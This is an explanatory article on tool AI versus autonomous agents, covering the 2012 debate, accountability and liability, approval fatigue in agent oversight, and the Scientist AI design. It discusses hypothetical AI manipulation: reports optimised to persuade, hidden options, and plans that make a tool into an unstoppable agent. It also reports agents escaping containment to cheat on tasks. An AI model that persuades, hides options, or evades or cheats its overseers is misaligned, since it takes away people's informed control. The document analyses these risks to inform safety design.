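# Tool AI: systems that inform human decisions and leave people accountable

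## What tool AI is and what accountability requires

Tool AI is a proposal to build artificial intelligence systems that analyse, predict and advise while people decide what to do and answer for the result. People usually contrast these systems with AI agents, which act on a person's behalf. Supporters hope to get most of the benefit of powerful AI without giving up control of it. They also hope to keep a person responsible for every decision, someone others can question and, if necessary, sue.

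A patient who needs a new hip could use either of two programs to find a hospital. The first reads the referral letter, compares the hospitals within reach by waiting time, price and surgical results, and shows a ranked list with the figures behind each ranking. The patient picks the third hospital because a sister lives nearby, and phones to book. The second program takes the instruction "get my hip done before spring", compares the same hospitals on the same figures, chooses one, sends it the patient's records, pays the deposit and puts a date in the calendar.

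A program that ranks hospitals and one that books an appointment may compare the hospitals in exactly the same way. The ranking program is a **tool** because it produces information or proposals for a person, who decides whether to act on them. The booking program is an **agent** because it chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no approval of each step. An **oracle** only answers questions, such as which local hospital has the shortest wait. It is a kind of tool as long as a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Other tools may also provide information nobody asked for, such as that a hospital on the list has stopped taking referrals.

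### Autonomy and generality

**Autonomy** is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving its steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision rather than a by-product of capability, because a developer can make even a very capable system ask before every action. They grade autonomy by the role that remains for the user. Their five roles, ordered from least to most system autonomy, fit the hip operation reasonably well.

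| The user's role | Booking a hip operation |
|---|---|
| Operator | The patient runs the search; the system helps on request, for example by summarising a hospital's results |
| Collaborator | Patient and system divide the work, and the patient can edit the shortlist or take over |
| Consultant | The system plans and searches, and asks the patient about preferences such as distance against waiting time |
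| Approver | The system does the whole job but stops for consent at certain steps, such as payment |
| Observer | The system books the operation while the patient watches |

Tool AI belongs near the top of this table, and the label gets harder to apply further down. An approver still says yes or no, but that approval may cover only a small part of the decision. For example, a patient who is asked only to approve the payment has decided little about the hospital.

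A **narrow system** is capable in one domain or task, unlike a general system. Narrowness is separate from autonomy. A bot that trades shares all day without asking anyone is narrow and autonomous. A chatbot that can discuss contract law, cooking and hip surgery, but responds only when somebody types, is general and mostly passive. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scored real systems on both properties from 0 to 5. Waymo's self-driving car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot with no access to outside software, got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality.

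These scores are judgement calls, and they describe a deployment more than a model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it could operate other software, the same generality score as ChatGPT-3.5 but a higher autonomy score of 3. Similarly, a chatbot with access to a browser and a payment card can become the booking agent.

How much damage a system can do also depends on what it has access to. Feng and colleagues describe a program that runs unsupervised in the background all day with access only to a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can do very little. A rule against general systems would still allow the trading bot, a rule against unsupervised systems would still allow the chatbot, and a regulator couldn't use either rule to judge how much damage a given system could do.

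### Two origins

The safety argument for tool AI dates from 2011 and 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a very powerful AI would be far safer as a tool than as an agent. He suggested it could work like Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. He made the argument first in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited exchange with a supporter of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He made it again in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

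The accountability argument is older and does not depend on superhuman machines. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson began making versions of it in the late 1990s, when a paper she wrote with Philip Kime traced both excessive concern for robots and excessive fear of them to confusion about what makes people human. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) is the fullest early statement of the argument. The title is harsher than the thesis, which is that robots should be "servants you own" and that nobody should build a robot that is a person.

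Bryson argues that whatever a robot does leads back to human decisions, however long the chain, because people design, make, own and operate robots and set their goals, either directly or by choosing how the machines will learn. When an ordinary tool causes damage, the fault usually lies with the operator, or with the manufacturer if the tool was badly made, and Bryson sees no reason to treat robots differently. A legal or public-relations arrangement that lets people blame the robot would let them escape their own responsibility. Bryson compares blaming the robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, for what their chain of command had made possible.

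The same chapter's smaller example of an unstaffed railway station is more relevant to everyday software. The station works well on most days, and may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk could. But when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or order a taxi to the airport. The company has saved a salary, but it has also reduced its responsibility to what the machine can do, and the company itself decided how much to spend on the machine.

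Bryson was also among the drafters of the EPSRC principles of robotics. In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group put its rules online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, later published them formally. They began by rejecting Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because those laws give orders to robots, and a real law has to address the people who design, sell and use them. In shortened form, the five rules are:

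1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Designers should not use the illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
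5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

For the fifth rule, the group preferred Britain's system for cars, in which the state keeps a register of who is responsible for each one, to its system for dogs, whose owners did not have to register at the time. A register would show an injured person whom to approach first, and the law could still divide the blame, for example between a designer who made a mistake and a user who modified the robot.

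According to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), the funders mainly feared that the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. But the participants insisted on human responsibility. They had seen how readily people identify with robots, and worried that companies and governments would exploit this by setting the machines up as the responsible party.

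"Tool" means different things in these two arguments. Karnofsky uses it for a design in which the system displays its result and stops. Bryson and the EPSRC group use it for a status, which a fully autonomous robot has as much as a hammer does. A self-driving taxi is a tool in Bryson's sense but an agent in Karnofsky's. Someone can therefore fully accept the EPSRC principles and still build agents, provided that a person is accountable for them.

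That proviso is harder to satisfy than it looks. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility*, points out that if humans are responsible and robots are not, replacing a person with a robot removes a responsible agent. A booking clerk can notice that something is wrong and explain afterwards what happened. When software takes over the clerk's work, somebody else has to take on that responsibility, perhaps the manager who bought the software or the doctor who clicks "confirm". The principles ensure that someone is named in the register, but not that this person had any control.

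### The parts of accountability

**Accountability**, as Bovens describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Any claim that someone is accountable should therefore specify who must answer, to whom, for what, and with what consequence.

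If the top hospital on the list has no intensive care unit, the patient has a heart condition, and the operation goes badly, the referring doctor may have to answer to a medical regulator for following the ranking, and could lose a licence. The clinic may have to answer to a court for how it set up the software, and could owe damages. The software company may have to answer to its customers, or to a court, for leaving heart conditions out of the calculation. These accountability relationships are separate, so one can work while the others fail. The software can supply evidence to any of these forums, such as a log or a fluent explanation, but it has no licence or money to lose.

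### What a person needs in order to answer fairly

A clinic could meet the formal requirements by having a doctor click "confirm" under every booking, but that doesn't settle whether it is fair to hold the doctor responsible. On the standard view, as described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people are morally responsible for an outcome only if their actions caused it and they understood the situation well enough. To meet these conditions when deciding with a machine's help, a person needs information, competence, time and the power to refuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's own institutions, covers all four in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

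The doctor needs enough information to see why the software ranked the hospitals as it did and what it left out. The EDPS asks for plain-language summaries of the reasoning, a confidence score with each output, and a record that links each decision to its grounds.

*Competence.* The reasons are useful only to someone who can judge them. A receptionist may read that the software gave little weight to intensive care and see nothing wrong. The checklist calls for expertise in the relevant field and training that covers the system's known failures.

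Overseers need enough time to review each decision. A doctor who must confirm forty bookings in an hour has ninety seconds for each, and even an able doctor can fail if the circumstances make proper review infeasible. The checklist proposes a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes an overseer's ability to act from whether acting is feasible in the circumstances, which depends on how often the overseer must step in, how much effort it takes and the consequences of a delay.

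*Power to refuse.* The doctor must be able to reject the proposal, and the rejection must take effect. This already has some legal force in Europe, where data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and warns organisations against fabricating human involvement. Formal authority may not be enough. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that staff may go along with a system because they fear trouble if they overrule it and it proves right. The later checklist therefore includes a right to halt the system without reprisal.

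Britain's school exams in 2020 are an example of what happens when outsiders can look on but not intervene. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on schools' past results, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm and was presented with non-disclosure agreements, while Ofqual's own external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied it. It would make little sense to hold those advisers responsible for the grades.

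By the same reasoning, when a condition is missing, we should look to whoever caused the gap. If the clinic set the pace at forty bookings an hour, the clinic should answer for what a doctor could not catch in ninety seconds. If the supplier hid the weights, the supplier should answer for that. The doctor still bears some responsibility, because signing for something you know you cannot check is a choice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also lists self-control and fitting intentions among its requirements for an effective overseer, who must be in a fit state of mind and willing to make the effort. No employer can supply these.

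Willing and well-equipped people can still make mistakes through **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or other evidence should prevail. The doctor knows about the heart condition, has ten minutes and is free to refuse, but confirms the list because it is usually right. When someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, EDPS regards the decision as automated in effect, whoever signed it. Evidence from medicine can help show how often this happens.

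### Who pays

When harm follows, a victim usually wants compensation as well as an explanation. Four legal terms cover most of the ground.

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The doctor confirms the booking without opening the patient's notes, which mention the heart condition. To win, the patient has to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have read the notes, and that reading them would have prevented the harm.

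**Strict liability** applies regardless of how much care the defendant took. If a tiger bites someone, its keeper is liable even if the cage met every standard. The victim has less to prove, but the court also has less reason to ask how anyone made the decision, so the victim can receive compensation with very little explanation.

**Product liability** makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by a defective product. For example, if a hospital pump with a faulty valve gives a patient too much painkiller, the patient can sue the manufacturer. This liability is often strict, which means the patient must prove that the pump was defective but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The details vary by country and type of defect.

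Under **joint and several liability**, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. Suppose the patient's loss is £100,000, and a court finds the software company 80 per cent to blame and the clinic 20 per cent. The patient can collect the full £100,000 from the clinic, which can then try to recover £80,000 from the software company. If the company has gone bankrupt, the clinic bears the loss, so a clinic has good reason to ask whether its software supplier is insured.

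## The 2012 proposal for tool AI and the argument that tools become agents

Karnofsky based his case for tool AI on the claim that working out what to do and doing it are separate steps in a program, so a programmer can keep the first and leave out the second.

He made the argument in May 2012, in his essay criticising the Singularity Institute. The institute wanted to develop "Friendly AI", an agent that would act on its own but whose goals would be good for people. Karnofsky complained that the institute simply assumed an advanced AI would have to be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reprint of that part of the essay, contains four premises:

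1. Software that chooses an action first calculates which action, A, would score highest on some measure, P, given a set of data, D.
2. It then does one of two things with A. A tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the runners-up. An agent carries it out.
3. In nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, so they can write instructions to display A instead of instructions to execute it.
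4. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software as broadly capable as a person, will probably work the same way.

It follows that an AGI could run in display mode, where Karnofsky thought it would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

In his main example, Google Maps, D is the road map and the traffic data, P might be a short travel time, and A is the best route. The program scores several routes and shows the one with the highest score. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the program. A self-driving car would do the same calculation and then start driving the route.

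Karnofsky expected display mode to prevent deception as well as unwanted actions. Neither step instructs the program to bring about a high P in the world, so nothing in the code rewards it for misleading the driver. The program may misinterpret the question and rank a bad route first, but that is an ordinary mistake that the driver has a chance to catch.

The fourth premise extrapolates from ordinary software. It relied on Karnofsky's intuition that any intelligent system has to list and score its options before acting, though he said he was not highly confident of this. He also answered some objections in advance. He argued that a program that improves itself could stop after a fixed number of rounds and leave a better tool behind, and that a program lacking data could recommend collecting more and explain why. If people built agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, he thought the remedy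 was security measures against launching unsafe agents. Later advocates of legal limits on agents propose something similar.

### Specifying a planner and checking its plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, published *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* in June 2012. His main complaint was that the short English instruction "just show me the plan" would take a very long program to implement.

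In the 2011 exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a tool as a loop that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and reports the action with the best score. Yudkowsky pointed out that no computer can try every possible action. Even route-finding programs use shortcuts that skip most routes, and a planner for medicine or politics would have to skip almost all possible plans. The plan it finds would therefore depend on its shortcuts as well as on P. The sketch also leaves out how the program would learn what the user wants, predict consequences and explain the result.

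A tool's recommendations can be hard to explain in a way that people can check. The full explanation for a pawn move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a tree of billions of positions. If a planning program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody can confirm that the protein would work by reading the sequence. A patient can much more easily check a comparison of five hospitals by waiting time.

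A summary also has to leave things out. Yudkowsky imagines two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The program should mention the music, but it can't list every consequence of every plan, so it needs some model of what people care about. Building that model is much of the problem that tool AI was supposed to avoid. If programmers instead score explanations by the results they produce, the program may find harmful ones. For example, when asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it could print a hopeless prognosis that leads the patient to give up treatment and die, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

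Karnofsky answered in the comments by describing a procedure. The program would print its plan using a fixed display routine that no score influences. People would question the program about the plan's effects and adjust it until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. He said developers already work this way. Hardly anyone could read the internal calculations of Google Maps, but a driver can judge the route from the map on the screen. He thought such testing was both faster and safer than trying to prove a program safe before running it. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far less complex than the human brain, so its success is weak evidence about AGI.

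Much here depends on how hard it is to check an answer without redoing the work. A bad route delays a driver by twenty minutes, and the next driver can avoid it. Doctors can test a new drug in trials that take years, but nobody can run a trial of a plan to reorganise the world economy. Karnofsky's procedure therefore suits tasks that people repeat and can undo, while Yudkowsky's objection holds for one-off plans with permanent effects.

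As a final step in the procedure, Karnofsky wrote that "more automation may be called for" once the program has reliably produced good plans. People would then no longer review the tool's plans.

### Plans that make use of the planner

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that nearly all of the problem lay in the summary. In *Tools versus agents* (2012) he observed that a powerful planner would output steps like "fund this laboratory, email this politician", and readers would depend on the program's description of where those steps led. He added that people abandon plans they come to dislike, and an abandoned plan achieves nothing. A program that takes this into account will favour plans that nobody wants to stop, or that nobody can stop in time.

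There is a good reply, which needs a distinction between two ways of scoring. Write *a* for a plan and *r* for the report that a person reads:

- Score by plan: choose the *a* with the highest expected P, given that people carry out *a*.
- Score by report: choose the *r* with the highest expected P, given that people read *r*.

The second method rewards persuasion, because a report affects P only through what its readers do next. A hospital program built this way might hide the hospital near the patient's sister if its surgical results are slightly worse and patients who see it tend to choose it. The first method takes the choice of hospital as given and estimates the result, so hiding an option gains nothing. A commenter on Armstrong's post made much the same point, that a tool's job is to report which plans score highest, not to raise P.

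This answers the worry about deception if programmers can keep to the first method, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's later argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). The best plan makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI itself, which is fast and clever. So for almost any goal, an honest calculation may show that the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this indirectly, by requiring people to consult the program at every step and do what it recommends.

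A reader objected that one could tell a tool to do a task and stop. Armstrong answered that the plan a program suggests before stopping can be one that makes it an agent. The person can refuse such a plan, or the programmer can exclude such plans from the search, but the person may have good reasons to accept. Another commenter noted that process automation normally moves from answering questions to acting, as administrators hand over whatever has been working. Armstrong's argument is most convincing in this form, which does not require the machine to have a hidden motive. He said that he could show the effect in a toy example, but that finding out how far it extends to real systems was a much longer project.

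### What a human reviewer costs

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, made the economic case that tools become agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that people would rather be driven to their destination than get good advice about driving there, so anyone who sells the result will take customers from someone who sells the advice. Having a human review the advice makes it even slower.

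Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show how much slower tool AIs are than agents. Speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part took. If a part that takes a share *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a job takes 30 minutes of machine work and 30 minutes of human review, and then the machine becomes a hundred times faster. Here *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 100, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98.

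| | Original machine | Machine 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| With the reviewer | 60 minutes | 30.3 minutes |
| Without the reviewer | 30 minutes | 0.3 minutes (18 seconds) |

With the reviewer in place, the job would take at least 30 minutes even if the machine were infinitely fast. Without the reviewer, it takes 18 seconds, 200 times faster than at the start. Removing the reviewer from the original process would only have doubled its speed, but removing the reviewer after the improvement makes the process 101 times faster, even though the reviewer does the same work as before.

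A company has some choices between these extremes. It could hire more reviewers, though it would need a hundred to keep up with one machine. It could also review only one job in ten, which brings the average down to 3.3 minutes. Reviewing fewer jobs makes sense if somebody can tell in advance which ones are risky.

A company also has to weigh the savings from dropping human review against the mistakes reviewers would have caught. Suppose each review costs £30, and reviewers catch one serious error in every thousand jobs, which would have caused £50,000 of damage. Review then prevents an average of £50 of damage per job, so a company that pays for its own errors should keep it unless the delay costs more than £20 a job. If the damage falls on somebody who can't recover the money from the company, the company saves £30 a job by dropping review and loses nothing. Amdahl's law alone therefore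 isn't enough to predict whether tools will survive, because that depends partly on who pays when the machine is wrong.

Gwern's examples come mostly from fields where speed matters a lot. If a person takes up half of a high-frequency trading firm's decision time, faster software can at most double the firm's trading speed, so such firms keep people out of these decisions. When software went wrong at one of them, Knight Capital, people struggled to find the problem before the losses mounted. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, human judgement was an advantage at first. By around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games.

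Chess is a favourable example for Gwern's argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the result is known the same day. People don't all agree on what makes a hospital the right choice, and the results take longer to learn. Gwern accepts that unusual situations, regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

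### Learning by acting

Gwern's second, more ambitious argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn.

Gwern counts many things as "actions". A neural network can choose which part of an image to process, how long to work on a problem, or which examples to train on next. A classifier trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would do better to request more photographs of cats. On one simple problem he cites, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error rate of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

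Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a glue fails, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. It would need roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only about ten if it always tested the midpoint of the remaining range, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

But a program can choose the ten temperatures without running the tests itself. It displays "test 500 degrees next", a technician tests the glue at that temperature, and the program displays the next one. Karnofsky's definition allows this because it doesn't limit how cleverly a tool calculates or what it recommends. Many of Gwern's examples are similar. They show the benefit of letting a program make choices inside a computation, not of letting it act on the world without approval.

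The harder cases need a great many trials. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. People couldn't have approved each move, but they didn't need to because the games took place inside a computer. Gwern's argument against tools is strong when a system has to practise in the real world, as with a robot learning to grip objects or a program learning to use other people's websites.

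He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, and more. Where acting doesn't help, it can limit itself to communicating, and where acting helps, it can do better. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V is the score that a strategy earns, then:

max V over A ≥ max V over T

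This is true of any set and a larger set that contains it. But the argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers can only use the ones that training produces. Gwern states that the argument assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough future for the gains from experimenting to outweigh the losses.

A simple example illustrates the second assumption. Suppose advice alone earns a clinic £10 a day, while letting the program act will earn either £12 a day or nothing, with equal probability, and nobody knows which until they try. A one-day trial earns £6 on average, which is £4 less than advice. If the trial succeeds, the clinic gains £2 on every later day, so the expected gain before the trial is £1 per later day. The clinic therefore needs four days after the trial to break even on average. With two days left, an agent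 that experiments will on average do worse than a tool.

The proof also assumes that V measures what people want. If V counts only the days a patient waits for a hip operation, an agent can outscore the ranking tool by booking the earliest date at a hospital far from the patient's sister, even though this leaves the patient worse off. A larger set of strategies contains more ways to score well without giving people what they want.

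A fair comparison would also set the agent against the tool and its user together, because the user knows about the sister. An agent could ask about such things, but the more it asks before acting, the more it resembles the tool. The proof concerns only performance, and an agent that has learned not to use the payment card still has access to it.

Gwern also acknowledges that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and sometimes need more data. He still expects them to outcompete tool AIs as tasks become harder and more valuable.

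Gwern's best point against Karnofsky may be about Google Maps itself, which he calls a "secret agent". So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, and the company presumably tests variations of the service to increase its use and advertising revenue. Each driver sees a tool that displays a route, but the business as a whole observes what drivers do, adjusts the display and observes again, which is close to scoring by report. YouTube made a similar change openly when it moved from predicting which video a viewer would watch next to a method that accounts for the later effects of its recommendations, though viewers still choose what to click.

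### Bounded services and large predictors

The most developed alternative to a single powerful agent was Comprehensive AI Services, a model the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In this model, general capability comes from a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task. One of those tasks is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover almost anything people want done. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe.

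For the hip operation, one service might summarise the medical records, another compare surgical results and a third draft the booking. If the patient needed something new, developers would build another service, without needing a general agent. Drexler's model includes agents as one type of product among many, but he denies that progress depends on them.

He has answers to most of the objections above. On speed, he distinguishes basic AI research from applications that act on the world. People can guide and monitor the research from outside its central loop, so they need not slow it down, though he accepts that applications raise other concerns. On manipulation, he relies on the distinction between the two ways of scoring, since advice can be optimised for its results, given that the client takes a certain action, without being optimised to make the client take it. On competition, he sees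 little pressure to hand *strategic* decisions to machines. A board that spends a month deciding whether to build a factory loses little by reviewing the plan for another day, whereas a trading firm could lose heavily from the same delay.

Drexler warns that the services in his model could help people build dangerous agents, that they could empower bad actors, and that competition may favour systems with "perversely appealing messages". Linking the services can also remove human control. A chain of bounded services that runs from the referral letter to the paid deposit without anyone's approval does what the booking agent did. With more suppliers involved, the patient might also find it harder to learn which one was at fault.

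Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, has made a narrower reply to Gwern. He agrees that people will build agents and doesn't insist on keeping a person in every loop. He argues that training a very large model to predict static data is an extremely effective way to turn computation into intelligence, and that a light "adapter" can then make the model into a chatbot or an agent. By his figures, the predictor accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5, the model in the first version of ChatGPT.

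That figure is out of date, because developers have since devoted much more computation to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The division of labour between predictor and adapter still matters. If most of the capability is in the predictor, people can have much of the benefit without an agent, which is also the hope behind Scientist AI, a later design for a predictor with no goals. But if the adapter is light, it is also easy to turn the predictor into an agent.

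### How the forecasts turned out

Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". For a while this prediction seemed accurate. The first general-purpose AI systems that millions of people used were chatbots, which displayed an answer and waited. But by 2025 and 2026, companies were selling agents that edit code and run tests, fill in and submit web forms, and change customers' bookings.

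The same model can often either answer questions in a chat window or operate a browser, depending on the software around it. This supports Karnofsky's third premise, that developers can choose between displaying and executing. But he wrongly inferred from this that they would usually choose displaying.

Karnofsky was also too optimistic about transparency, and he changed his mind well before the chatbots arrived. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents probably explained why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the dangers of AI. After getting to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no mainstream academic field could be considered expert on those dangers. A longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds technical reasons. Reinforcement learning might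 make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool, and modern neural networks made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer. He still thought tools had some potential, but considered the approach more likely to prove infeasible than he had before.

Gwern's economic forecast has held up best. Companies wanted finished work and moved quickly from chatbots to agents. He also expected that military promises to keep a person in control of drones would weaken, and notes that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. His forecast about learning has a more mixed record, because the models that made agents practical got much of their ability from predicting text that people had already written.

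Yudkowsky was right that most software acts without asking for permission. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver, and factory robots don't display suggested movements for workers to copy. But he expected it to be very hard to make a machine understand ordinary language and what people care about, whereas current chatbots can easily recognize that a grandmother would miss her music collection. His other worry, that people would be unable to check long, complicated output, has held up better.

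People turned tools into agents openly, because agents saved them time. No machine had to persuade them with a cunning plan of the kind Armstrong described.

### When approval becomes a formality

Most of these agents still ask for permission at some point, but two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that this keeps a person in charge of the important steps.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They looked for what an outsider could learn about how each system acts and how people can hold someone to account for its actions. Forty documents clearly showed the use of outside tools, and 37 clearly showed monitoring records. Only 6 made clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent. Four showed that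 the checking was independent of the system that acted, 2 explained how to recover from a mistake, and 1 described how an affected person could challenge an action.

These figures cover only public information, and companies may have controls they don't describe. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. The gap is still large. They stress that when a check happens matters as much as whether it happens, because a request for confirmation after the payment has gone through "records consent too late". A hospital patient could have a complete log of what the booking agent did and still be unable to get the deposit back.

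Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool results faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly interrupts users with requests for approval. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

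Meanwhile, the reviewers get less practice at the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even less likely.

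This is a position paper, and its evidence varies in strength. Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested their hypothesis of a feedback loop. Some of the evidence that skills decline comes from users' own reports, or from early studies of people writing essays with chatbots, which is quite different from supervising an agent. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise a sequence of actions already under way.

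If fatigue shrinks the 30-minute review in the earlier example to a 30-second glance, a company can get most of the gain in speed without removing the reviewer. The job then takes 0.8 minutes, 75 times faster than at the start, and the reviewer still signs every decision. But the reviewer has even less time for each one than the doctor who had ninety seconds for each booking.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies. Users could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Agents could ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and present related changes together. Employers could rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work unaided, and plant known errors to see whether they notice. Some of the remedies have drawbacks. Another suggestion, measuring how long each reviewer takes, is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the figures to judge performance.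 There is also early evidence that users dislike designs that discourage them from relying too heavily on AI, so a company that adds such checks may lose customers to one that doesn't.

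## Scientist AI: a predictor meant to have no goals

Scientist AI is a design for a general AI system that estimates how likely things are and leaves others to act. Its lead author is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award. The design revives Karnofsky's hope of building intelligence without building an agent. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, it would also check what agents are about to do and block dangerous actions.

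In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues trace the danger of agents to the two main ways developers train them. A model trained to imitate human text may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and one trained by trial and reward may find unintended ways of earning the reward. Their alternative is modelled on an idealised scientist, who tries to understand the world without trying to change it. By September 2026, Bengio was describing recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified (*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*).

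### Theories and answers

The system has two parts. A **world model** proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. An **inference machine** takes a question and averages over the theories to find the probability of an answer.

Suppose infections have risen after hip operations at one hospital, and the cause might be faulty ventilation or a contaminated batch of implants. Shorter theories start with a higher probability, because each extra bit (binary digit) needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability. The world model then multiplies that by how probable the data would be if the theory were true. If the ventilation theory is two bits shorter, it starts out four times as probable as the implant theory. But if the infection records are eight times as probable under the implant theory, that theory ends up ahead, at 2/3 against 1/3.

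A manager asks whether infections would fall if the hospital replaced its air filters. Suppose the chance is 0.9 if the ventilation is at fault and 0.3 if the implants are. The inference machine outputs 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. A program that used only the more likely theory would output 0.3. Ordinary training often produces this overconfidence, because a network that has found one good explanation of its data does no better by also considering a second.

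Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks would approximate both steps. Bengio and colleagues expect describing the world to be much simpler than answering questions about it. For example, a page of code can hold the rules of Go, but playing well takes a large network. The inference machine could practise on examples from the world model, just as AlphaGo practised against itself. More computing power would then bring its answers closer to the correct average, given the data and the starting probabilities. At the time of publication, researchers had used the key methods only on short theories in specialised fields.

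### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances. A system has a goal in this sense if it favours one outcome over another, as a chess program favours winning. Its affordances are what it can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be very intelligent and have no affordances. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it is meant to have no goals and can only return probabilities.

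The main safeguard is to train the network only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this consequence-invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Under this rule, developers couldn't release two versions and keep whichever predicted better in use, because that might reward a version for influencing events to match its predictions. They could use what happened after release only as ordinary observations in the data for a later training run.

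As further safeguards, the 2025 design has the system start afresh with each question, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. Each question should also have a single correct probability, so the system can't choose between answers based on their effects. If a question assumes something impossible, any probability is as good as any other, so the system should reject such questions.

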